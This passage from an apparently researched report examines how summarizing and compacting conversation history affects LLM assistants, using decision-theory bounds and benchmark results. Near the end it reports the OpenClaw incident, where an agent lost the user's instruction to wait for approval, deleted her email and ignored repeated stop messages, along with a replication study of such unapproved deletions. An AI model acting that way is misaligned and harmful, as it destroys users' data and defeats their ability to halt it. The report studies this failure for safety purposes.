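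The theory is furthest from real use in how it treats feedback. A benchmark has a reference answer for every question, but users seldom grade what an assistant does, and Ben can only complain about an unapproved email after it has been sent. DeMem handles unreliable feedback well. Its LoCoMo score fell only from 91.1% to 88.9% when the researchers reversed 20% of the feedback scores at random. But that experiment is weak evidence of how DeMem would perform with users who give no feedback, or give it only when annoyed.

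Most of the tests were also about facts. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) argues that memory benchmarks generally check whether a system can recover information, not whether the information affects what the system does. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues therefore wrote 401 questions that depend on something the user implied earlier. In their opening example, a user preparing for an exam wants to avoid distractions, and much later asks whether to start a new TV series. GPT-4o with the full conversation scored 63% on LoCoMo and 21% on the new questions. Mem0 scored 57% and 16%.

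Newer systems' scores on this test vary widely. *PreCoMem* (2026) reports 22%, and *JustMem* (2026) reports 63%, about twice the score of the best system it was compared with. *T-Mem* (2026), which stores triggers meant to link a memory to later situations, reaches about 75%, only five points below its LoCoMo score.

DeMem's tests didn't include these questions, but they did include 30 questions about preferences from another benchmark, LongMemEval. With GPT-4.1-mini, DeMem scored 92% on them and Mnemis 89%, a difference of less than one question. The model scored 15% when given the full history instead. In a test of planning group trips, where later plans depend on what earlier travelers asked for, DeMem completed 3% of the tasks and the systems it was compared with completed none.

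A grouping that is perfect for today's request can still fail on a later one, because the theory covers only one decision at a time. Suppose a fourth user, Dan, has said "Let me see this one before it goes." Showing a draft is best for both Dan and Ben today, so their histories can share a memory state. Once Dan has approved the reply, the assistant should send his next one without asking, but it should still wait for Ben's approval. If the assistant has kept only the memory state, it can't tell the two histories apart.

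*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns of a related problem: merging situations merely because they have the same best action destroys guarantees about learning. A stricter rule, *bisimulation*, merges two situations only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to equivalent situations. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) derives this rule as the case of lossless compression. Bisimulation keeps Dan's and Ben's histories separate.

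## How summary errors add up over later turns

Dan's and Ben's histories could safely share a memory state for one reply but not for the next. Finding out how much a summary hurts performance over a whole session requires a model in which the assistant keeps acting and rewriting its memory.

### Decisions about a hidden state

The standard model is the *partially observed decision problem*, usually called a POMDP. A hidden state determines how good each action is. At every turn the agent acts and receives a reward and an observation that partly reveals the state. The state may then change, and the action can influence how. For the email assistant, the hidden state includes what the user wants and facts such as whether the user is traveling. The observations are the user's messages and the incoming mail.

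The history gets longer at every turn, but the agent can do as well as possible with only its belief about the hidden state. It updates this belief in two steps. First it works out which states could come next, and how likely each one is. Then it multiplies each state's probability by how likely that state was to produce the new observation, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new b(s′) ∝ P(y | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

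Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the action and y is the observation. For a preference that never changes, the first step leaves b unchanged.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this model to an assistant and its user. In its *assistance game*, both players receive the same reward, which depends on something fixed that only the user can see (W in this report's notation). The assistant has to learn W from what the user does. This gives the user a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, even though neither is rewarded for teaching or learning itself.

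Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies amounts to solving a partially observed problem with a single decision maker. The hidden state consists of the task state and W. The decision maker chooses the assistant's action and a rule for what the user would do under each possible W (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The assistant can therefore play its part in a best pair of strategies knowing only the task state and its own belief about W, so it can forget each message once it has updated that belief.

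The result assumes that the user and the assistant agreed on their strategies beforehand, so the assistant knows how the user would act for each thing they might want. An example from the paper shows how much this matters. A user values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The user makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A user who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the user. If the user makes one of each instead, those two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

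Two paperclips are therefore weaker evidence from a user who is ignoring the robot than from one who is trying to teach it. Remarks to an email assistant also need to be interpreted in light of how the user communicates. If the assistant has kept only its belief about what the user wants, and then learns that this user says "maybe later" to mean no, it can't reinterpret the old messages because it no longer has them.

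A wrong assumption about the user can leave the user unable to correct the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyze a game in which a user and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only sensible move for the shape the user wants, but it is also one of two sensible moves for the other shape. Suppose the robot assumes that the user is ignoring it and gives the right shape a probability of 0.2. When the user places the side block, the robot raises that probability only to 0.33 and finishes the wrong shape. The user could not have corrected the robot by placing a block on top instead, because that move fits only the wrong shape. The robot builds the right shape if it assumes that the user chooses moves to inform it.

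### Information states

Computing a belief takes a full probabilistic model of the user, which no assistant has. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general account of which compressions of history are good enough. An *information state* is a memory state that meets two conditions, whatever the history and whatever the assistant does next:

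1. The memory state gives the same expected reward for the current turn as the full history does.
2. The memory state gives the same probabilities for the next memory state as the full history does.

An assistant that acts on an information state can do as well as one that acts on the full history. The history itself is an information state, and so is the belief, but some problems have much smaller ones. For a machine that wears out between inspections, its condition after the last inspection and the time since then are enough. An email assistant could record a user's whereabouts in the same way, with a note such as "in Lisbon as of June 3". The note would not be an information state without the date.

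Both conditions are necessary. An empty memory meets the second, since it is certain to be empty at the next turn too, but it is useless for estimating rewards. A note that reads "show the user a draft" can meet the first condition for both Dan and Ben today. It fails the second if their notes are supposed to differ tomorrow, because today's note can't be used to predict which one will come next.

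Many assistants keep a running summary, which they update without going back to the full history:

new summary = update(old summary, latest observation, assistant's action).

Subramanian and colleagues show that, for a memory of this kind, one can replace the second condition with the requirement that the summary predict the next observation as well as the full history does. The new condition is easier to check but stricter than necessary. Suppose the history shows that a newsletter arrives every Tuesday. A summary that leaves this out is worse at predicting the inbox, but the user loses nothing. The original condition allows the omission, as long as later summaries also leave the newsletter out.

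No real summary meets these conditions exactly. An *approximate information state*, or (ε, δ)-AIS, includes an estimate of the reward and a prediction of the next memory state. For every history and every action, the reward estimate must be within ε of the true expected reward, and the predicted probabilities must be within δ of the true ones. Here δ bounds the *total variation* distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities (many authors use half this sum). A δ of 0.002 means the prediction misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability.

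### The error recursion

In a session of T turns, each action at turn t has a highest total reward that an assistant with the full history could expect from then on. An assistant with only a memory state can estimate this total by working backwards from the last turn, using its reward estimates and predictions. V̂ₜ is its estimate for the best action, and αₜ is a bound on how far its estimates at turn t can be from the true values.

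No reward is left after the last turn, so the error there is zero. At any earlier turn, the error has three sources:

- The estimate of the current reward can be off by ε.
- The estimated value of the later turns can be off by αₜ₊₁.
- The assistant averages the value of the later turns using slightly wrong probabilities. This adds at most δ times half the *span* of V̂ₜ₊₁, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values.

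Adding these up gives the recursion

αₜ = ε + δ × ½ span(V̂ₜ₊₁) + αₜ₊₁.

The assistant then picks the action with the highest estimate. It may have undervalued the best course of action and overvalued the one it chose, by up to α₁ each, so over the session it loses at most 2α₁ compared with the best use of the full history.

If the session has no fixed end, one can give less weight to later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each turn of delay. This is equivalent to supposing that every turn has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. The loss is then at most 2α, where

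α = (ε + γδ × ½ span(V̂)) / (1 − γ).

Suppose that each turn's reward lies between 0 and 1. The span of the future value is then at most the number of turns left, and for a session of T turns the bound becomes

2α₁ = 2εT + δT(T − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.002, this gives:

| Turns | Due to reward errors | Due to prediction errors | Bound on lost reward | Share of the highest possible reward |
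|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.45 | 3.45 | 6.9% |
| 200 | 4.0 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 21.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 999 | 1,019 | over 100% |

Making the session four times as long multiplies the first term by four and the second by about 16. The second term grows faster because an error in predicting what comes next can affect every later turn, while an error in estimating a reward affects only one. From 981 turns on, the bound is at least as large as the total reward available, so it guarantees nothing. The discounted version gives a bound of 5.9 for sessions that last 50 turns on average, and 83.6 for an average of 200. These figures are higher because some sessions run much longer than the average.

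Both kinds of error can vary from turn to turn, and prediction errors raise the bound more when they come early. One bad summary with a δ of 0.02 can add as much as 4.0 to the bound at the first of 200 turns, but only 0.2 when ten turns are left.

### A bound, not a forecast

Losses can grow with the square of a session's length. Suppose two ways of replying look equally good from the summary, but the full history shows that one carries a 0.1% risk, each time it is used, of making the user revoke the assistant's access to the mailbox, after which the assistant gets no reward. The summary's predictions are then wrong by exactly 0.002. If the assistant always picks the risky way, it loses an average of 1.2 turns' worth of reward over 50 turns and 18.6 over 200, about half of what the bound allows for prediction errors.

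Most summaries should do much better than the bound, which describes the worst case. In that case, every wrong prediction confuses the best possible future with the worst, and all the errors make the wrong action look better. Subramanian and colleagues also give a tighter version that counts a prediction error only to the extent that it changes the expected value of the future, so misjudging when the newsletter will arrive adds nothing to the bound.

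The general bounds on lost reward can be very loose. Subramanian and colleagues derive one for an assistant that keeps an approximate belief. If the belief is off by 0.01 and sessions last 50 turns on average, the bound is 148, nearly three times the total reward available.

An ε of 0.01 is also hard to achieve, because it has to hold for every history. In the example of the client's email, sending a reply without asking was worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Ben. If the compressor drops Ben's approval rule, the two users may have the same summary. Any single estimate for that summary must then be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. With an ε of 0.5, the bound equals the session's whole reward. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee if the compressor can drop such a rule, even rarely.

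### When old errors fade

An assistant often corrects its mistakes as new messages arrive. The theory of *filter stability* describes when this happens. A *filter* here is a belief that an agent updates with each observation. The filter is stable if two agents that start with different beliefs converge as they see the same observations. A mistake in the starting belief then eventually stops mattering.

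*Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2019) describes two ways an error in an agent's belief about a hidden state can fade. The state may *mix*, meaning that it changes so much that its past no longer matters. Or the observations may be informative enough to reveal the state regardless of what the agent believed before.

Their main theorem combines the two, using a measure of overlap. To find the overlap between two sets of probabilities, take the smaller probability for each outcome and add these up. Let s be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states, and q the smallest overlap between their observation probabilities. At each step, the expected distance between the wrong belief and the right one shrinks at least by the factor

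(1 − s)(2 − q),

provided this is below 1.

Suppose a user is either at home or away each week. The chance of being at home the next week is 80% for a user who is at home and 60% for one who is away, so the overlap s is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Suppose also that the week's first message comes from a laptop 70% of the time when the user is at home and 30% when the user is away, and otherwise from a phone. Then q is 0.6 and the factor is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. After four weeks, the expected error in the assistant's belief about the user's location is at most about 0.012 on a scale that goes up to 2, so losing track of where the user was in May has almost no effect by July.

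Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, use this result to justify a very simple memory that keeps only the last N observations and actions. The agent starts each window from a standard belief and updates it with the window's contents. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) points out that such a window isn't usually an information state. But if the starting belief's influence on the filter fades exponentially fast, the loss from using the window also shrinks exponentially as N grows. Kara and Yüksel's proof requires that the designer know how the hidden state changes and how it produces observations.

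A fixed preference doesn't mix, because a user who wants to approve every email this week will want the same next week, and a user who doesn't still won't. The overlap s is therefore 0 and the factor is 2 − q, which is never below 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A window of recent history will not contain a rule that the user stated once in the first week. A sliding window suits facts that go out of date, but not instructions that a user expects to give only once.

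The belief can still recover, but only if the user provides new evidence. In the earlier example of a user's taste for formality, losing all four remarks raises the squared error from 0.2 back to 1. One new remark reduces it to 0.5, and four reduce it to 0.2.

New evidence doesn't always bring two beliefs closer together right away. McDonald and Yüksel give an example with three hidden states in which two beliefs start 0.3 apart and the expected distance between them grows to 0.37 after one observation. Their theorem also requires that the mistaken belief not rule out the truth. An assistant that has recorded "user does not need to approve emails" with probability 1 can't recover by updating its belief, however many hints the user gives.

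Losing a fixed rule from a running summary therefore works much like losing access to the mailbox. If each turn had a 0.1% chance of permanently removing the approval rule, the assistant would lack it for an average of 1.2 turns out of 50, or 18.6 out of 200. Finding the real rate would require experiments on repeated summarizing. Users also change some preferences, and how long the old version persists depends on how the assistant updates its memory.

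### How well the theory fits language models

The theorems apply to decision problems in general. Treating an assistant's summary as an approximate information state is an interpretation, and none of these papers measures ε or δ for an assistant that serves real users. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, does treat language models as approximate compressors of belief and derives how an error in the compressed belief adds to the lost reward, but assumes the size of that error rather than measuring it.

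The first difficulty is that language models sample their summaries, so the same history can produce different summaries on different runs. Sinha and Mahajan allow random updates if the randomness is independent of everything else. Subramanian and colleagues extend their bound to sampled memory states by requiring the two conditions to hold only on average over the samples.

As stated, this extension fails in a simple case. Suppose a session has one turn, in which sending a reply is worth 0.6 given the history and showing a draft is worth 0.4. The compressor writes "prefers sending" 60% of the time and "prefers drafts" 40% of the time. The assistant takes either note to mean that the preferred action is worth 1 and the other 0. Averaged over the notes, its estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the reward error is zero and the theorem implies no loss. But the assistant acts on whichever note it receives,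 so its average reward is 0.52 instead of 0.6.

The original theorem still applies if each random draw counts as an extra observation. Its conditions must then hold for every summary the model might write, including the rare one that omits the approval rule. Averaging over the possible summaries would hide that case, even though a running summary that loses the rule will still lack it in later turns.

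A second difficulty is learning what to keep. Subramanian and colleagues propose training the compressor to minimize a weighted sum of ε² and δ². This works in simulations, where the software provides the reward after every action. Sinha and Mahajan point out that researchers studying learning in partially observed problems generally assume, without saying so, that the agent can see its rewards. Users seldom grade replies, so an email assistant can't simply learn ε from its own logs.

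Prediction is easier to learn because the assistant sees the next message. But a compressor trained only to predict messages would learn to keep the details that best predict them, such as who writes to whom and when. This training would do little to make it keep a rule that affects the user's messages only when the assistant breaks it. A designer could instead train the compressor to reduce a model's uncertainty about the hidden state, but that might not increase reward.

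The third difficulty is that wording affects how a language model acts. In the theory, two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that a language model will often act differently on them because the texts differ in order, length or formatting. If a user says "check with me first" and then "keep it short", reversing the two remarks should not change the belief, but nothing in the way a language model works guarantees that it will act the same way in both cases.

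As a remedy, Chattopadhayay and Halder compute the belief in separate software and show the model the resulting probabilities instead of the history. They tested this on a simulated network attack and on Tiger, a standard problem in which the agent listens for clues about which door hides a tiger. With the software, the model earned more reward and made more consistent decisions. However, the designer must specify how the hidden state changes and how likely each observation is in each state. That is possible for small test problems, but not for everything a user might want and every way of saying it.

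Even a correct belief doesn't ensure a good decision. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that a model which sees only the belief acts consistently on it, but the model can still consistently choose bad actions. Subramanian and colleagues' bound assumes that the assistant always picks the action with the highest estimated value. If its choices fall short of that by up to η per turn, the bound on lost reward rises by ηT over T turns. With η = 0.01, the increase is 0.5 over 50 turns and 2 over 200. A better summary would not remove this loss, since an assistant can misjudge an action even when the whole history is in its context window.

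## What assistants miss with the full history in view

An assistant that sends an unapproved email after compaction might also have sent it with the full history in its context window. Judging a compressor therefore requires knowing how well the same assistant would have served the user without compression. In many tests, assistants are far from perfect even with the full history, and they sometimes do better with a short summary.

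### What a history is worth

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) measures the value of information by the loss it lets an assistant avoid. The *reader* is the model that acts on a history or a memory state. The *original value* of a history is how much the best possible reader could reduce its average loss by having the history instead of nothing. The *retained value* is the same quantity for the memory state. The *realized value* is the reduction that a particular reader achieves.

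In the paper's example, an agent has to plan three linked projects. There is a 50% chance that Quince is finished and a 50% chance that Rue's audit receipt is valid. The third project, Verbena, is a joint release that can go ahead only if both are true. The loss from a wrong decision is 1/4 for Quince, 1/4 for Rue and 1/2 for Verbena.

Without any history, the best reader is wrong half the time about Quince and half the time about Rue. It should hold the release, which is wrong one time in four. Its average loss is 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8. The full history settles both facts and reduces the loss to zero, so the history's original value is 3/8.

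Suppose the compressor records only whether Quince is finished. The best reader still has to guess about Rue and Verbena, which leaves a loss of 1/4, so the retained value is 1/8. A second reader departs from its default plan only when it has both facts. That plan treats Quince as unfinished and the receipt as invalid, and holds the release. This reader's loss is 3/8 with or without the memory state, so the realized value is 0.

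Adding the receipt to the memory state raises this reader's realized value from 0 to 3/8. The gain is larger than the 1/4 the compressor lost because, without the missing fact, the reader also could not use the fact it already had.

Realized value can also exceed retained value if the reader does badly with no memory. A reader that assumes everything is ready when it has no memory loses 5/8 on average. If it makes the best use of the note about Quince, its loss falls to 1/4, so the note seems to be worth 3/8.

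Lin and colleagues then measured realized value on 3,075 questions from three benchmarks of long conversations, LoCoMo, LongMemEval and PersonaMem. For each history, the model DeepSeek Flash wrote a ledger of at most 4,096 bytes, roughly 1,000 tokens, without seeing the questions. Two readers then answered each question using no history, the ledger, up to 4,096 bytes of passages found by a keyword search for that question, the ledger and passages together, or the full history.

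| Benchmark | Reader | Nothing | Ledger | Search | Ledger and search | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | DeepSeek Flash | 16.7% | 39.7% | 52.4% | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 22.5% | 44.6% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 53.8% |
| LongMemEval | DeepSeek Flash | 8.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 59.8% | 66.8% |
| LongMemEval | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.8% | 45.0% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 66.2% |
| PersonaMem | DeepSeek Flash | 45.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% | 59.6% | 62.6% |
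| PersonaMem | GPT-4.1-mini | 36.5% | 55.9% | 50.3% | 59.8% | 59.3% |

With the ledger alone, readers scored between 52% and 85% of what they scored with the full history. On LongMemEval, both readers failed about a third of the questions even with the full history, so compression didn't cause those failures. Where the ledger and search beat the full history on LoCoMo, the lead came from trick questions that the conversation doesn't answer. On the other 1,540 questions, the full history scored about two points higher.

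The prompt also affected the comparison. On LoCoMo, DeepSeek Flash scored nine points lower with the full history than with the search results when it had to give a structured answer with sources, but one point higher when it had to give a short phrase. The evidence was the same under both prompts, so part of the apparent harm or benefit of compression came from the prompt.

### Information a reader can use

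Mutual information, like retained value, counts everything an ideal reader could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the problem with encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. The paper's alternative, *predictive V-information*, counts only what a chosen set of predictors V can use. V might be everything that one language model can do with a given amount of computation. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) writes it,

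I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise about Y, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve after reading X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information.

Let Y be whether the email user requires approval, with both answers equally likely. The full history settles the question, so it holds 1 bit of information about Y. Suppose a model given this history of half a million tokens is right at best 75% of the time. Its remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits, so only 0.19 bits are usable. If a summary gives the answer in 90% of cases and the model never misreads it, the summary has 0.9 usable bits. A good summary therefore increases usable information, even though no processing of the history can increase its mutual information with Y.

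Like any count of bits, V-information doesn't measure how much each mistake harms the user. It also reflects the best predictor's average performance across cases, so a model can still do better in a single case by ignoring the input.

### Preferences that stay in the conversation

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question whose usual answer would violate it. For instance, a user who has said they don't like jazz asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. In different versions, the user stated the preference outright, revealed it by accepting or rejecting suggestions, or mentioned it in passing. The models received the uncompressed history, with up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

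When the user had stated the preference outright, most models followed it less than 10% of the time after only ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. Three stronger models answered questions about restaurants, with and without a sentence reminding them to consider what the user had said they preferred:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
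| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so at ten turns Gemini 1.5 Pro could find and apply most preferences but didn't do so unprompted. At 300 turns the reminder no longer helped, which suggests that the model could not find the preference. Models were also better at recognizing a suitable answer than at producing one. At 3,000 tokens with no reminder, six models picked the right option out of four between 42% and 74% of the time.

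Making models attend to preferences caused new errors. Some models acknowledged the preference and then recommended something that violated it, and others invented preferences the user never expressed. Oddly, adding unrelated preferences to the conversation made Claude 3 Sonnet follow the first preference more often, perhaps because the added ones worked as a reminder.

These models are now old, but distance still matters for some newer ones. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models followed preferences less well as the context grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, most clearly in the GPT-5 series. At a fixed length, placing the unrelated conversations between the preference and the question lowered scores further.

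When the preference appears in a list of memories in the prompt, current models have the opposite problem. *PairPref* gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a list of 16 memories and tested them on pairs of situations, one where the preference applied and one that called for setting it aside. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. For example, when a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-serve urn, Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later. The scoring left out pairs in which a model offered alternatives for both situations. Some users would have found those answers helpful, so the success rates may be a little low.

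### Requests spread over several messages

Users often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for programming, arithmetic and four other kinds of task, and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

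Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given complete. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. The scoring even favored the split conversations because it counted the best of several attempts, as Laban and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version.

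Most of the damage was to reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and keep building on that solution after the user had supplied information that contradicted it.

The problem is smaller in newer models but persists. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward in early 2026 and found accuracy drops of up to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, measured gaps of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on complete instructions,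 so skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at piecing the request together. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar decline with every document retrieval method it tested.

Training can remove most of the gap, at least in small models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained models to answer requests split across several messages the way they answer complete ones. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This supports the view in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that models can do these tasks but fail to work out what the user means.

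### When a summary beats the full history

Assistants can do worse with the full history than with a summary of it, because the history also contains text that misleads them. An assistant with unlimited computation would never do worse with the history, because it could write the summary itself.

In a further test, Laban and colleagues had the simulated user restate every request in a last message. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%. The same list of requests in a fresh conversation scored 91%. The model had the complete request both times, so the earlier exchange, including the model's own failed attempts, accounted for the remaining 14-point gap. The fresh list is in effect an ideal summary, with all of the user's requests and nothing else. The Decoder reports that the researchers similarly recommend that when a conversation goes wrong, users have the model summarize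 the requests and start a new chat from the summary.

Discarding everything the assistant has written is too crude, though. When Li and colleagues replayed split conversations with each of the assistant's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", scores rose by only three points on average. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, half of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software but fell by 13 on programming, possibly because later requests built on earlier code. Some of these changes are due to chance, since models can give different answers when rerun.

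Whether a summary helps with a particular wish depends on three probabilities. Let k be the chance that the compressor keeps the wish, s the chance that the reader follows it when it is in the summary, and f the chance that the reader follows it when it is in the full history. If the reader never gets it right by luck, the summary does better when

k × s > f.

As readers improve, a compressor has to omit less to be worth using for reasons other than cost. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.6, it has to keep the wish only 63% of the time. For a better reader, with say s = 0.98 and f = 0.95, it has to keep the wish 97% of the time.

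### Separating the two failures

To find out whether the compressor or the reader is at fault, an experimenter can run the same request three times: with the full history, with the memory state, and with the memory state after restoring the missing item. Suppose a compressor has dropped the approval rule and the assistant sends an email without asking. The other two runs narrow down the cause:

| Full history | Memory state | Rule restored | Likely cause |
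|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Sends | Waits | The compressor dropped a rule that the reader would have followed |
| Sends | Sends | Sends | The reader doesn't follow the rule even when it has it |
| Sends | Sends | Waits | The compressor dropped the rule, and the reader also overlooks it in the full history |
| Waits | Sends | Sends | The summary lost or distorted something else that matters |

Because models vary from run to run, the comparison needs many repetitions. If the assistant waits in 80 of 100 runs with the full history, 50 with the memory state and 75 with the rule restored, compression causes 30 more failures, and the missing rule accounts for 25 of them. Compression does not cause the 20 failures that occur with the full history.

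The restored item can also act as a reminder, and Zhao and colleagues' results show how strong that effect can be. The experimenter should therefore put the rule where the compressor would have put it, in similar words, and run a control that adds an unrelated instruction of the same length. Even with these precautions, restoring one item can recover more than the compressor lost, as the three-project example shows.

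Lin and colleagues used records of real software and research projects to test restoring a paragraph that a model had dropped from its memory. The model had revised the memory to help with one project and lost the status of a report that belonged to another. With the paragraph restored, a model reading the memory could again give the report's status and still handled the first project. The restored memory fitted within the original size limit, so the limit had not forced the model to drop the paragraph.

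A related test, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), points to a failure to infer changed preferences from available evidence. Its questions concerned simulated users whose preferences had changed after an event such as a promotion. The users mentioned the event but didn't say what they now preferred. On 200 of these questions, where guessing would score 20%, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with six months of conversation and 27% with only the relevant parts. Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and 58%. Irrelevant text was therefore not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11, which suggests that the models could often use the new preference once it was stated but failed to infer it from the conversation.

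The same two models' scores fell to 21.5% and 42% when they wrote notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record changed preferences, and then answered from the notes alone.

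## What a single summary leaves out

Unlike the note-taking instructions in HorizonBench, Anthropic's standard prompt for compaction doesn't mention preferences at all.

### How compaction works

In the simplest form of compaction, software counts the tokens in the conversation and asks a model for a summary once the count passes a threshold. Anthropic's developer page *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. OpenAI lets developers choose the threshold and uses 200,000 in its examples. An application can also request a summary at other times, such as between two tasks.

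In its default prompt, Anthropic tells the model that the summary will replace the conversation and should let the model continue the task. Anthropic asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Developers can write their own prompt, which replaces the default completely.

Compaction does not change the developer's standing instructions or tool descriptions, because the software sends them separately from the messages. Anthropic's threshold version drops every message before the summary unless the developer pauses the process and puts some back. The on-demand version in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* can keep the last few turns word for word and summarize only the older ones. This preserves the latest request, but a side constraint may be in one of the oldest messages, which are summarized.

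OpenAI's service returns an encrypted summary that people aren't meant to read, so a user can't check whether it contains the approval rule. Automatic compaction carries over the latest settings, such as the output format, and any tools the developer added during the conversation. But if a user asks for an output format in an ordinary message, that request isn't guaranteed to carry over.

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) gives an example in which an agent works through five customer support tickets and replaces its history with a summary whenever the history exceeds 5,000 tokens. The first summary replaced 15 messages. It kept the task, the task description's rule to handle tickets one at a time, the outcome of two tickets, some quirks of the tools and the next step. It left out the help articles and the full text of the replies.

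Navid warns that summaries lose details and, for chats, offers a longer prompt that asks for the user's constraints and preferences. In the demonstration, a user asks three questions about Python and expresses no preference about style. The summary still lists Markdown headings and short code blocks as a style to preserve. These were the assistant's own habits, but a model that reads the summary could mistake them for the user's preferences.

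### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, an open-source assistant called OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta (Fortune, 2026). According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent lost the instruction when that happened.

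Yue's screenshot shows four messages sent within about three minutes, beginning with a question about what the agent was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to delete old mail, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. A bad summary could explain why the deletions began, but not easily why the agent ignored these messages, since Yue sent them after the deletions had started. The software may not have passed them to the model while it was busy.

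The explanation comes from Yue herself, who was not sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The AI Incident Database (2026) entry lists a single news report and no technical investigation.

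### Repeating the case in a test

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set up a similar situation. They gave an agent 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. Its context was compacted once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's own prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

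The researchers made 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, with slightly different wording, for 100 sessions. No session had a deletion before compaction, and 30 had at least one afterwards. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the instruction, the number fell to 13.

Only five of the 20 summaries contained the instruction, so it was missing in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), compared with two of the 25 that still had the instruction (8%). Losing the instruction did no visible harm in the other 47 sessions without it, so a designer who watched only for unauthorized deletions would miss most of the sessions where it was lost.

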